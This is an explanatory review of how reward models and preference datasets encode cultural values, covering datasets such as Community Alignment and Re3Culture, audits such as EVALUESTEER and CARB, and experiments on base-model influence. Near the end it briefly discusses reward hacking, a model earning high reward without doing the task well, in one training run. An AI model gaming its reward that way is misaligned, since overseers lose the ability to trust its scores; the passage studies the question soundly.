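Asking a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" made the sets much more varied. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-minded one rose to 53%. The team calls this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely. The team's training experiments suggest that the added variety largely determines whether a model can learn such preferences at all.

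### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build an open dataset, Community Alignment, in the same five countries. They collected it in two waves in 2025 through a data-labelling company that paid between $28 and $90 an hour. In conversations of two to four turns, annotators chose among four responses, first to prompts the team supplied and then to prompts of their own. For the opening turn, the team offered one default Llama response and three varied ones.

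| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Choices linked to an annotator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typical (median) comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The property in the last row of the table makes the dataset useful for studying disagreement. With only one annotator per prompt, a researcher cannot tell whether an unusual choice reflects a group's taste, a personal taste or a mistake, whereas with ten or more the researcher can see how annotators are divided. Because each annotator's choices are linked, researchers can also use methods from social choice theory that don't work on anonymous data. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons,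 which could help to separate a preference for certain values from a preference for clear prose.

The team designed the supplied prompts to measure disagreement on the same question, but the instructions for generating them excluded politics, human rights, and physical and mental health, which include some of the subjects on which cultures are most likely to clash. Annotators could bring up religion, family or politics in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged the responses to those prompts.

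The team wanted annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI, but the people it recruited were younger and better educated. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. In the United States, only 8% had no education beyond secondary school. Many people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. A second wave of recruitment narrowed some of these gaps. The team also selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

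### Values on paper and values in a situation

Community Alignment covers no East Asian country. Re3Culture, the dataset that Yao and colleagues built, covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with more than 700 participants in total and at least 150 from each culture. Prolific had only dozens of workers from China and Singapore, so the researchers recruited through local companies. Participants had to show a sustained connection to the culture across several indicators, including nationality, length of residence, main language, family background and the culture they said they belonged to, so residence alone was not enough. The team sought variety in age and gender within each culture, as well as in region in China and ethnicity in Singapore.

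Participants first completed two standard questionnaires about their values. They then picked realistic questions that they considered important and distinctive for their culture, selected and ranked the values that should decide each one, and wrote their own answer instead of choosing between model responses. This avoids the problem of uniform candidates, because nobody has to pick the least bad of four similar responses. It also takes far more effort per data point, and the dataset has about 6,000 such answers, compared with Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons.

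Because Yao and colleagues had both kinds of data from the same people, they could test an assumption behind much of the research on culture and AI, that survey answers reveal what someone would want in a specific case. One of the questionnaires measures ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as conformity and self-direction. If a participant's questionnaire put self-direction above conformity, for example, the researchers checked whether the participant also ranked them that way when answering a concrete question. The questionnaire predicted the order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

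Part of the shortfall may be measurement error, because a language model translated the participants' own value labels into Schwartz's ten categories, and its mistakes would pull the result toward 50%. But the participants' priorities also changed with the topic, which a fixed profile cannot capture. Averaged over the four cultures, conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and social justice, but self-direction had about three times the weight of conformity in questions about personal life choices. A reward model fitted to a country's average questionnaire answers would miss that reversal.

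In the questionnaire answers on Schwartz's values, the average distance between demographic groups in the same culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. The demographic groups are smaller than the cultures, so chance inflates the distances between them more, and the true gap between the two figures is probably wider. Still, a random subset of the target community represented the whole community better than people from another culture did, even when the subset was smaller.

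Re3Culture separates people's own values from what they believe their community expects, a distinction that most preference data ignore. Participants answered once for each, and the two sets of answers differed. Someone might favour a care home for an ageing father while knowing that the neighbours would disapprove. Either set could be used to train a reward model for a culture, but the resulting models would differ. When Yao and colleagues had language models play members of each culture, the simulated answers were closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values in nearly every case. They were also closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. Simulated annotators are cheap, but a dataset built from them would probably present a culture's public norms as its members' private preferences.

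### Who is still missing

All these datasets rely mainly on people who do paid tasks online, and most require English. PRISM is 99% English, which excludes anyone who cannot comfortably discuss religion or politics in English. Community Alignment is mostly in other languages, but annotators had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English. Its Hindi data therefore come from people who also know English, a group with more schooling than most Hindi speakers.

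Grouping people by country hides more of the differences among them in some places than in others. About 26% of Community Alignment's Indian annotators identified as Dravidian, the group of peoples whose languages include Tamil and Telugu, but they could work only in Hindi or English. PRISM's analysis groups countries into regions, and 94% of its Middle Eastern participants were from Israel.

Sample sizes limit what anyone can conclude about a single country. PRISM's British and American samples had at least 300 people each, which leaves at most 900 for the 33 country studies, or fewer than 30 each on average. If half of 27 randomly chosen people prefer a response, the true share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. Researchers who train reward models on PRISM by country have to work with samples of about this size. The margin is about 8 percentage points either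 way for Re3Culture, which has 150 people per culture, and under 2 for the YouGov survey, which has 3,000 per country, though only for the prompts on the list.

Neither the YouGov survey nor Re3Culture includes an African or Arab country. Many of these countries lie toward the traditional, survival-oriented corner of the Inglehart-Welzel map, opposite the corner where the 21 models scored. The models' lean is most likely to conflict with what people want there, but almost nobody has asked those people to judge a response.

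## Audits of finished reward models

Developers rarely publish enough about a reward model's training data to show whose judgements went into it, but anyone with access to the finished model can test which responses it scores higher. In an audit, researchers choose prompts and responses, score them with the model, and look for patterns in the scores.

Three audits from 2025 directly address culture, and two of them seem to contradict each other. Elle found that reward models matched the opinions of less-educated people in the American South better than those of other Americans. Ghate and colleagues, who built the EVALUESTEER benchmark, found that reward models favoured secular answers and, less strongly, self-expressive ones. The third audit, CARB, tests competence. Its questions usually name a culture, and the reward model has to recognise the answer that fits.

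| Audit | Reward models | What they score | What the scores are compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elle | Seven open models from 2023–24 | Answers to opinion surveys, and replies from PRISM | The answers of social groups, mostly American |
| Ghate and colleagues (EVALUESTEER) | Four LLM judges and two classifiers from 2024–25 | Two replies that imply opposite values | The two ends of ten World Values Survey questions |
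| Zhang and colleagues (CARB) | More than 60 judges and classifiers | Four replies, one of them marked correct | An answer key for ten cultures |

### Comparing rewards with survey answers

Elle adapted a method that researchers first used on language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned Pew Research Center surveys of Americans into a dataset called OpinionQA and used it to compare language models' answers with those of different social groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the GlobalOpinionQA dataset to make a similar comparison for the rest of the world. A chat model is awkward to survey because it may refuse a question or give an answer that isn't one of the options. A reward model avoids both problems because it only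 has to score each option.

OpinionQA has 493 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships, with answers from 60 overlapping groups defined by age, income, religion, region and other traits. The reward model sees each question with its list of options and scores every option as the answer. The formula mentioned earlier, called softmax, turns the scores (r) into percentages:

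share of answer a = e^(r(a)) / (sum of e^(r) over all the answers)

Elle then measures how closely these percentages match those of a group:

match = average over all questions of (1 − D / D_max)

Here D is the distance between the two sets of percentages, and D_max is the largest distance possible. A match of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible. For answers with a natural order, such as "a very good thing" to "a very bad thing", D is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many percentage points have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set into the other. For answers without an order, D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the percentages option by option.

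The match varied more between reward models than between groups. Elle converted the conversations in PRISM into multiple-choice questions. On these questions, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver, a model built for research on safe training, to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models from the OpenAssistant project. The other five models scored between 0.81 and 0.89.

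The order of the groups was more stable. Elle ranked the OpinionQA groups by how well each reward model matched them, and the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. Southerners and people with little formal education ranked highest. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who identified with neither main party also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low.

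### What a good match can mean

A reward model with no preference between answers can score very well on this measure. Suppose a question has two answers and a model gives both the same reward, so its percentages are 50 and 50. The model matches an evenly split group perfectly but scores only 0.60 (0.62 by the Jensen-Shannon distance) against a group that splits 90 to 10, although nothing in the model favours the first group over the second.

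The size of the rewards matters as well. Take a group in which 60% choose answer A and 40% choose answer B:

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Model's percentages | Match with the group | Answer that best-of-N would keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 95 / 5 | 0.65 | A |
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 0.90 | Either |
| −0.1 | 48 / 52 | 0.88 | B |

The model in the first row agrees with the group's majority but has by far the worst match, because its probabilities are too extreme. The model in the last row would give most of the group the wrong answer every time, yet it matches nearly as well as the indifferent model. Some of the spread between 0.732 and 0.930 may therefore come from differences in how widely the models space their rewards.

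A reward model's indifference between answers could also explain part of the group ranking. People at the political extremes probably agree with one another more than moderates do, so their answers would concentrate on one option, and a model with nearly flat rewards would match them poorly. It would match a divided group better. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by ranking the groups for a hypothetical model that gives every answer the same reward. If the South still ranked first, the ranking would reflect differences among the groups more than the preferences of the reward models.

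Even taken at face value, the headline result on education and region is one of the less secure ones. The seven models agreed closely on how to rank income groups (correlation 0.91), supporters of different parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), but much less on education (0.42) and region (0.45). On PRISM the correlations were lower overall, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the trait. PRISM is also less suited to this comparison, because only one person judged each conversation, so different groups' scores come from different conversations.

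Elle found that changing the order of the options, their numbering and the amount of explanatory text in the prompt left the ranking of answers much the same, but computing limits restricted this check to one survey question. The models are also old, the largest having 13 billion parameters, and Elle planned to repeat the work on newer ones.

### EVALUESTEER: the same question, answered two ways

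Ghate and colleagues avoided the problem of percentages by comparing a reward model's scores for two replies to the same prompt. The replies imply opposite answers to a survey question, and the higher-scoring reply counts as the model's choice.

The researchers sorted about 94,000 World Values Survey respondents into the four corners of the Inglehart-Welzel map, then picked 18 value profiles from them that covered all four. They combined each profile with 16 sets of style preferences, covering every combination of long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold, to create 288 imaginary users.

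For the conversations, the team paired each of 24 survey questions (the ten behind the map and 14 on other subjects) with a real prompt from PRISM. GPT-4o wrote two replies to every prompt. Each had to make sense as an ordinary answer and lean toward one end of the survey question without quoting it. GPT-4o then rewrote the replies in all 16 styles. With four style variations per conversation and six ways of pairing the replies, there are 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 comparisons.

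That number is a poor measure of how much the benchmark shows about default leans. Most of the total comes from multiplying users by styles, and the users are irrelevant when a reward model judges without a profile. The evidence on values comes from ten survey questions, with one prompt each.

The replies seem to express the intended values and styles. The team kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always identified the right reply when told the relevant value and style, and human checkers judged 98.6% of a sample from the ten core questions valid. Because of this filter, the replies probably express their values more clearly than most real replies do.

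Without a user profile, the six reward models favoured the following replies:

| Subject of the survey question | Reply the models favoured | Agreement among the six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance of God | God is not important | High |
| Priorities for society | Self-expression and quality of life over economic and physical security | High |
| National pride | Low | High |
| Respect for authority | Less of it | High |
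| Life satisfaction | Low | Moderate |
| Political participation | Low | Moderate |
| Abortion, homosexuality, trust in other people | Varied by model | Low |

On average the models also leaned liberal on abortion and homosexuality. Their lean toward self-expression was only moderate, partly because low life satisfaction and low political participation both count toward the survival end of the map. Their secular lean was stronger. Ghate and colleagues place the models in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contains 29% of the survey's respondents, compared with 41% in the opposite corner, which is traditional and survival-minded.

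Most of the models preferred replies that were long, cold and hard to read, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred short ones. If the secular replies had happened to be longer, a preference for length would have looked like a preference for secularism. But every value appears in every style, so a preference for length can't explain an apparent preference for secularism.

There are other possible explanations. The two replies are not always opposites. On abortion, for example, one may just be more neutral than the other. A reply that treats God as central to the user's life also assumes something the prompt didn't mention, while a secular reply assumes less. A reward model might score the religious reply lower because assistants are supposed to be neutral, even if it would correctly predict that many users are religious. The result is much the same for a religious user, but a developer who wanted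 to correct it would need to know the cause.

All the conversations are in English, and one language model wrote all the replies. However, the result agrees with the survey of 21 assistants described in the previous section, which used different prompts and compared the models with different people. Nearly all of those assistants also came out secular and self-expressive in English.

### How both results can be right

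OpinionQA covers only Americans, so it can show which Americans a reward model resembles most, but not how the model compares with the rest of the world. EVALUESTEER locates a model on a world map but doesn't compare it with groups inside any one country.

The two audits also convert rewards into results differently, and this probably matters more. Suppose a reward model always scores the secular answer 0.2 higher than the religious one. Elle's method converts that gap into a 55% to 45% preference for the secular answer. In EVALUESTEER, the secular answer wins every time, so the model looks 100% secular.

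Suppose, for illustration, that 45% of Southerners, 80% of people in the Northeast and 30% of people worldwide would choose the secular answer. The model's 55% gives it a match of 0.90 with the South and 0.75 with the Northeast. The same rewards would therefore make the model "best match" the South in the first audit and lean firmly secular in the second. In best-of-N sampling, everyone would get the secular reply, so the second audit better predicts what users see.

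The two audits also score different kinds of text. Elle's test uses phrases such as "a very good thing", which look nothing like the responses a reward model sees in training, while the replies in EVALUESTEER resemble ordinary assistant responses. The audits also have no reward models in common. Elle's seven are a generation older, and three of them come from one project. Running both tests on the same models would show how much of the disagreement is due to the models and how much to the method. Until then, the secular lean is the better supported finding for current reward models, and "Southern and less educated" is best read as a result about one measure applied to one set of older models.

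### Averages that hide opposite biases

Elle also used two tests in which some answers are clearly worse than others. In BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, one passage describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown", except in a version where the passage adds that the Christian confessed. Beaver never chose "unknown" in any of the 31,372 questions. When the passage showed that the stereotype was wrong, Beaver still chose the stereotyped answer 60% of the time. The smaller Pythia model, by contrast, tended to choose "unknown".

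In the second test, StereoSet, a model chooses the best continuation of a sentence from a stereotype, its opposite, and something irrelevant. Several models chose about equally among the three. This probably reflects poor comprehension rather than an absence of prejudice, because they chose irrelevant continuations such as "dog wants a walk" about as often as sentences about the person described. UltraRM consistently preferred the stereotype, but a developer who had run only the first test, BBQ, would have thought it a safe choice because it was one of the most accurate models there.

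*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found the same inconsistency in stronger models, using preference pairs made from existing datasets on bias, safety, morality and ethical reasoning. Leading reward models favoured replies that went against stereotypes of race and religion, but favoured replies that matched stereotypes of gender and profession. When the results were averaged, the two tendencies almost cancelled out and the models looked neutral. Of five models examined in depth, the one that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. Averages could mislead cultural audits in the same way. A reward model that is too secular on questions about family and too traditional on questions about work could end up in the middle of the Inglehart-Welzel map and suit hardly anyone.

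The dialect bias measured in reward models also depends on the test. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) reported biases against African American English. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found more mixed results. One experiment used 1,200 reasoning tasks written in both Standard American English and African American English, and compared the rewards an answer received with each version of the task. Some reward models penalised the African American English version, but the penalty varied with the task and the model. In a second experiment, the reward models scored single words as if each were a complete response. Words found only in the African American English texts received higher rewards than words found only in the Standard American English ones.

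The first of these experiments compares rewards for two different prompts, but Bradley-Terry training only constrains the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt. A reward model could add 5 points to every response to prompts in one dialect without changing its loss. This bonus would not affect best-of-N sampling, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. It would matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example to decide which conversations to keep as training data. To find out whether speakers of a dialect get worse answers, researchers would have to check whether the ranking of the responses changes when the dialect of the prompt does.

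### CARB: recognising the right answer for a named culture

CARB tests a different ability, using 8,576 questions with four possible responses each, so random guessing would score 25%. Its ten "cultures" are actually languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan therefore share one label, as do Spain and Mexico, and the United States and Britain. The benchmark covers no cultures from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

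The questions cover everyday customs, values, safety (mostly how to respond to offensive messages) and language (mostly idioms). Averaged over the ten cultures, the best generative reward model, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 75.9%. The best classifier, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 73.0%.

Scores on general benchmarks would not have predicted this very well. M-RewardBench, the usual test for languages other than English, consists of questions about chat, safety and reasoning that its makers translated from an English benchmark into 23 languages. RRM-7B, a judge trained to reason before it answers, scored 79.9% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench but 40.9% on the parts of CARB in those languages. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to training data that consist mostly of mathematics and code.

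Reward models generally did better in languages with more training text, but not always. The highest score was 85.3% in German, 77.5% in English and 70.4% in Arabic. In English, a classifier beat all the generative judges. Unusually subtle questions on language use partly explain the English results. In one, the reward model must choose the most polite way to decline an after-work invitation. The correct response ends with "love to join another time", while a wrong one says "maybe I can join next time". A generative judge scored the candidates almost equally. Zhang and colleagues count this as a weakness, but it may equally mean that the question has no single right answer.

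Reward models scored highest on safety, mostly around 80%, but this area tests little cultural knowledge. In one Spanish example, the user swears about the police arresting a hacker. The correct response scolds the user for bad language and explains why the police are important. A reward model with ordinary safety training and very little knowledge of Spain could prefer this response to one that joins in the swearing.

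Values were the hardest area and the least consistent across cultures. The meaning of this result depends on how the benchmark's makers decided which answers were correct.

### Who decided which answers were correct

For questions about customs, language models wrote the correct response from a reference passage on the right culture and the wrong responses from passages on other cultures. A question about China, for instance, might get wrong answers based on American or Mexican customs. Software then checked that the correct response was close enough to the reference passage and the wrong ones far enough from it. The answer key therefore records a reference work's description of a culture, whether or not anyone in that culture prefers the response.

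Three student annotators checked only 200 questions for each culture, relying on the source passages and on machine translations back from the original language. The main text of the paper gives agreement as above 80%, but the detailed figures are 81% for whether the wrong responses contained errors and 72% for whether the correct ones were culturally appropriate. When GPT-4 checked the whole benchmark, the figure for correct responses was 65%. If the answer key is doubtful for about a quarter of the questions, a score of 76.5% may be close to the best any model could achieve, and a gap of three or four points between two models may not mean much.

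Qwen3-235B, which ranked first, was also one of the 24 models that generated responses for the benchmark. This could have helped its ranking if judges tend to recognise or favour writing like their own.

The value questions have a more basic problem. In one example, the prompt tells the model to answer as a Japanese person and rate from 1 to 10 how much it agrees that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The correct response gives a score of roughly 8, based on a single figure for a group of 1,353 Japanese respondents. The three wrong responses all complain about modern technology, and two of them give a score of 1. A Japanese person who thinks technology has done more harm than good would be marked wrong. A reward model could also get the question right without knowing anything about Japan, by assuming that most people everywhere like technology.

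This example also shows why a high CARB score is little evidence of which culture's preferences a reward model favors by default. The prompt names the nationality, so the test measures whether the model can adjust its judgments when told the user's culture. A model could pass easily and still prefer secular answers whenever the prompt doesn't mention that culture.

### Content or surface

A reward model might also find the right answer for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues tested this by altering 100 correct responses about customs in each of three languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and measuring how much the scores changed. They made four kinds of change:

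| Change to the response | Example | Should the score change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse the cultural content | Chinese people value individualism, instead of collectivism | Yes |
| Remove the name of the culture | "People value collectivism" | No |
| Translate the response | A Chinese question with a Spanish answer | No |
| Rephrase it | The same claims in other words | No |

Scores from the best of five classifiers and the best two of five generative models changed most in response to the first change. The weaker models' scores changed more in response to the other three. These models would give an accurate answer a lower score for leaving out the word "Chinese" but would barely lower the score of a response that attributed the opposite values to Chinese people. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to mention the user's country often and to get its customs wrong.

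The last column of the table is open to argument, though. Someone who asks a question in Chinese has good reason to be annoyed by an answer in Spanish, and an answer that doesn't name the country it is about is less clear. Zhang and colleagues accept both points, and say that rephrasing, the one change that should make no difference, had the smallest effect. They also had to measure generative judges indirectly, by the probability each model gave to producing the response itself. That measure correlated only moderately with the judges' actual verdicts, from 0.53 on values to 0.71 on ordinary chat. The failure to detect reversed content is therefore the most convincing part of the result, and the evidence for it is stronger for classifiers than for generative judges.

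In a related test, the team translated responses into all ten languages and scored them against the original question. All the reward models scored the same content differently across languages, although the stronger ones were more consistent. Two models, built on Llama and Gemma, favoured English. A third, built on Qwen, was most consistent when the question was in Chinese.

### Does the audit predict the assistant?

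The best reason to pay attention to CARB is that it predicts the cultural competence of trained policy models. It accounted for more than 60% of the variance, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench.

The second figure depends heavily on one suspicious entry. The published results list a model called ArmoRM twice, with completely different scores, and the second entry has an M-RewardBench score of 31%, while every other model scores close to 60% or higher. Without that entry, M-RewardBench accounts for about 35% of the variance on one of the two tests that GPT-4o graded and 23% on the other. CARB is still clearly the better predictor, but M-RewardBench has some predictive value.

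The best-of-N results are a useful second source because they don't depend on that entry. The team used 20 reward models to select responses from four policy models and compared the rankings on three tests of cultural competence. In all twelve combinations of policy model and test, the rankings correlated more strongly with CARB (0.34 to 0.83) than with M-RewardBench (0.02 to 0.41).

Mainly knowledge carries over from the reward model to the assistant trained with it. The tests given to the trained assistants cover local facts, customs and sayings, and compare the answers with reference answers, much as CARB does. A reward model that judges answers about Korea more accurately helps to produce an assistant that answers questions about Korea more accurately. Neither Elle nor Ghate and colleagues trained any assistants, so they did not test whether a secular lean in the reward model produces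 an equally secular assistant.

When Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the policy model's reward rose for about 100 steps and then fell, while its output became more random. They describe this as reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task well. But a model that is hacking its reward should keep earning high training rewards while its results on an independent test get worse. Here both the training rewards and the test results declined, which looks more like unstable training.

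### From a lean to its cause

It is much harder to explain a reward model's lean than to detect it. The secular lean found in EVALUESTEER could come from the base models' training text, the annotators, too few traditional responses for annotators to choose from, or an AI judge that already had the same lean. Any of these would produce the same scores. Ghate and colleagues point to the cultural make-up of both the training text and the annotators, which is plausible, but their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

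Comparing finished reward models doesn't establish what causes their preferences, because the models differ in too many ways at once. In CARB, for example, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen-based reward model was most consistent in Chinese because Qwen learned from a great deal of Chinese text, and that the other two favoured English because Llama and Gemma learned mostly from English. That fits their results, but the Qwen-based model also comes from a different developer, with its own preference data and training methods. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers have to train the reward models themselves and change one thing at a time.

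## Training experiments that trace where the lean comes from

To find the source of a reward model's lean, researchers have trained models that differ only in the base model, the candidate responses or the annotators. They trained reward models only in the base-model experiments. In the others, they trained assistants directly on preference data, so those results are indirect evidence about reward models.

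### The base model: scoring a whole vocabulary

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In an exhaustive token search, researchers ask a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the response. This ranks every one-token answer, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which ones are worth testing.

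An early search of this kind found that two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored different words. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the base model was responsible. They studied ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3.

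The researchers measured the difference with a psychological dictionary called the Big Two. Its agency words are about achieving individual goals, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom". Its communion words are about relationships with other people, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Many entries are stems, and the researchers wrote out the completions by hand because an automatic search would have counted "winter" as a form of "win".

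The team asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The second half tests whether a high score for "family" reflects something like a value. If it does, "family" should rank high as the best thing and low as the worst. A reward model that gives the word a high score in any context will rank it highly for both kinds of question.

Agency and communion passed this check. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

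The Llama-based models favour agency only by comparison with the Gemma-based ones, as both families have more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Llama-based models' top ten included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words on average, while the Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues also tried a dictionary of words for five moral concerns, with less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference on care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both questions, which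 suggests that part of the difference has to do with the words themselves and not with how good the models rate what they describe.

### The gap before preference training

The team then compared the probabilities that the base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, gave to the same words, and found the same split between agency and communion. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text. The reward models' developers therefore can't have introduced it with their preference data.

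A second method turns the difference between two language models into a reward. The formula given earlier for an optimally trained policy, π ∝ π_base · exp(k · r), can be solved for r:

r(x, y) = (1 / k) · log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Normally π_base and π are the same model before and after training. With Gemma as π_base and Llama as π, the formula gives the reward that would train Gemma to answer like Llama.

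Tokens that neither model would ever write dominate this ratio. If a token's probability is one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. A word whose probability goes from 1% to 30% gets only 3.4, though users would notice only the second difference. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first figure to almost nothing and the second to about 0.53. They tested the measure on a copy of Gemma they had trained to answer with ten words related to authority, and it picked out all ten.

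For the "greatest thing ever" question, the token "Freedom" scored highest in the comparison from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. The team repeated the comparison for every pairing of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with the Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

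### The same preference data on different base models

The ten reward models came from several developers, who used different data and training methods. To rule out these differences as causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. The pairs came from either the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000, or samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved a copy of the model and searched its vocabulary again.

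The gap between the two base models was widest at the first saved copy. During training on Skywork, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model moved the other way, raising "marriages" and "families" and lowering "accuracy". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, when the gap had narrowed but not closed.

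| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still open, but smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mostly gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, reward models from another team | More than 630,000 | Large |

The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered, and the team needed about 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate the gap. A large developer could collect that many, but it is far more than anyone has collected from most countries. PRISM, for instance, has about 27,000 comparisons across all its participants.

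A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its lean did not shrink at all during training on 100,000 Skywork pairs. The last row of the table is harder to interpret because the team behind those reward models used a training method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

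These experiments covered only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the team tracked them mainly with one question. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so full training might remove more of the base model's influence. One-word answers are also very unlike the text reward models usually score. At the end of training on Skywork, the Qwen-based model's highest-scoring token was "ERCHANTABILITY", probably a fragment of the word "merchantability" from software licences. The Llama-based model's top five included "groot", "LOVE" and ".SUCCESS". Few preference pairs involve such answers, which may be why the base model influences their scores so much. However, in earlier work, members of the team searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens and found similar patterns.

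Agency and communion also aren't categories of national culture. Psychologists use the terms to describe personality, motivation and stereotypes, and the dictionary builds on research into letters of recommendation, which tend to describe women in more communal terms than men. Qwen's lean toward communion isn't good evidence of Chinese collectivism, because Gemma, which comes from an American company, leans the same way relative to Llama. The closest counterparts to traditional values on the Inglehart-Welzel map are authority, loyalty and sanctity. These come from the other dictionary, which covers moral concerns, and the check with the worst thing failed for them. The study shows that a reward model can inherit values from its base model, but not that the secular lean found in the audits is inherited.

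### The candidate responses

Preference training can correct a base model's lean only if the preference pairs contain the relevant contrast. Negatively correlated sampling, described earlier, raised the share of four-response sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. If responses were independent and each had the same chance of being traditional, an annotator would have to read about 23 to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

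The method works because the model writes all four responses in a single output, so each response depends on those before it. The instruction that Zhang, Milli and colleagues used doesn't mention religion, tradition or any other value on the map, which suggests that the models can write traditional answers but rarely do so by default. Increasing the randomness with which a model picks each word did not reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the values.

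The team then tested whether this variety affects what a model can learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate responses. They discarded the participants' ratings and had GPT-4o pick the response closer to a chosen value. The values were the four ends of the map's axes, used one at a time. This simulates an annotator who judges every pair by tradition alone, for example. Real annotators are much harder to learn from, because most of the reasons they give for their choices concern helpfulness and accuracy. If a training method can't learn a value from this simulated annotator, it is unlikely to learn it from real ones.

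The team trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and measured how often GPT-4o judged a trained model's answer to be closer to the target value than the original model's answer:

| Candidate responses | Win rate after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| Independent samples from one model, Llama 3.3 70B | Close to 50%, or chance |
| The original PRISM responses, sampled independently from 21 models | Close to 50% |
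| Four responses at a time from Llama 3.3 70B, with the instruction to vary values | About 70–90% |

The figures summarise three fine-tuning methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also uses the rejected ones. It uses the reward-model loss given earlier, but the reward is the log ratio of the probabilities that the trained and original models give a response, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. The third is a form of reinforcement learning in which GPT-4o supplies the reward. Showing the model ten examples in its prompt, without any training, also worked better with the varied candidates.

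Varied responses from one model were more useful than independent responses from 21 models. The 21 models come from different developers but share a default lean, so adding more of them mainly adds similar answers. Variety even helped the models learn the secular and self-expression values they already favoured, which makes sense because these comparison-based training methods all rely on a difference between the responses. If both responses are secular, the model may learn something about wording instead.

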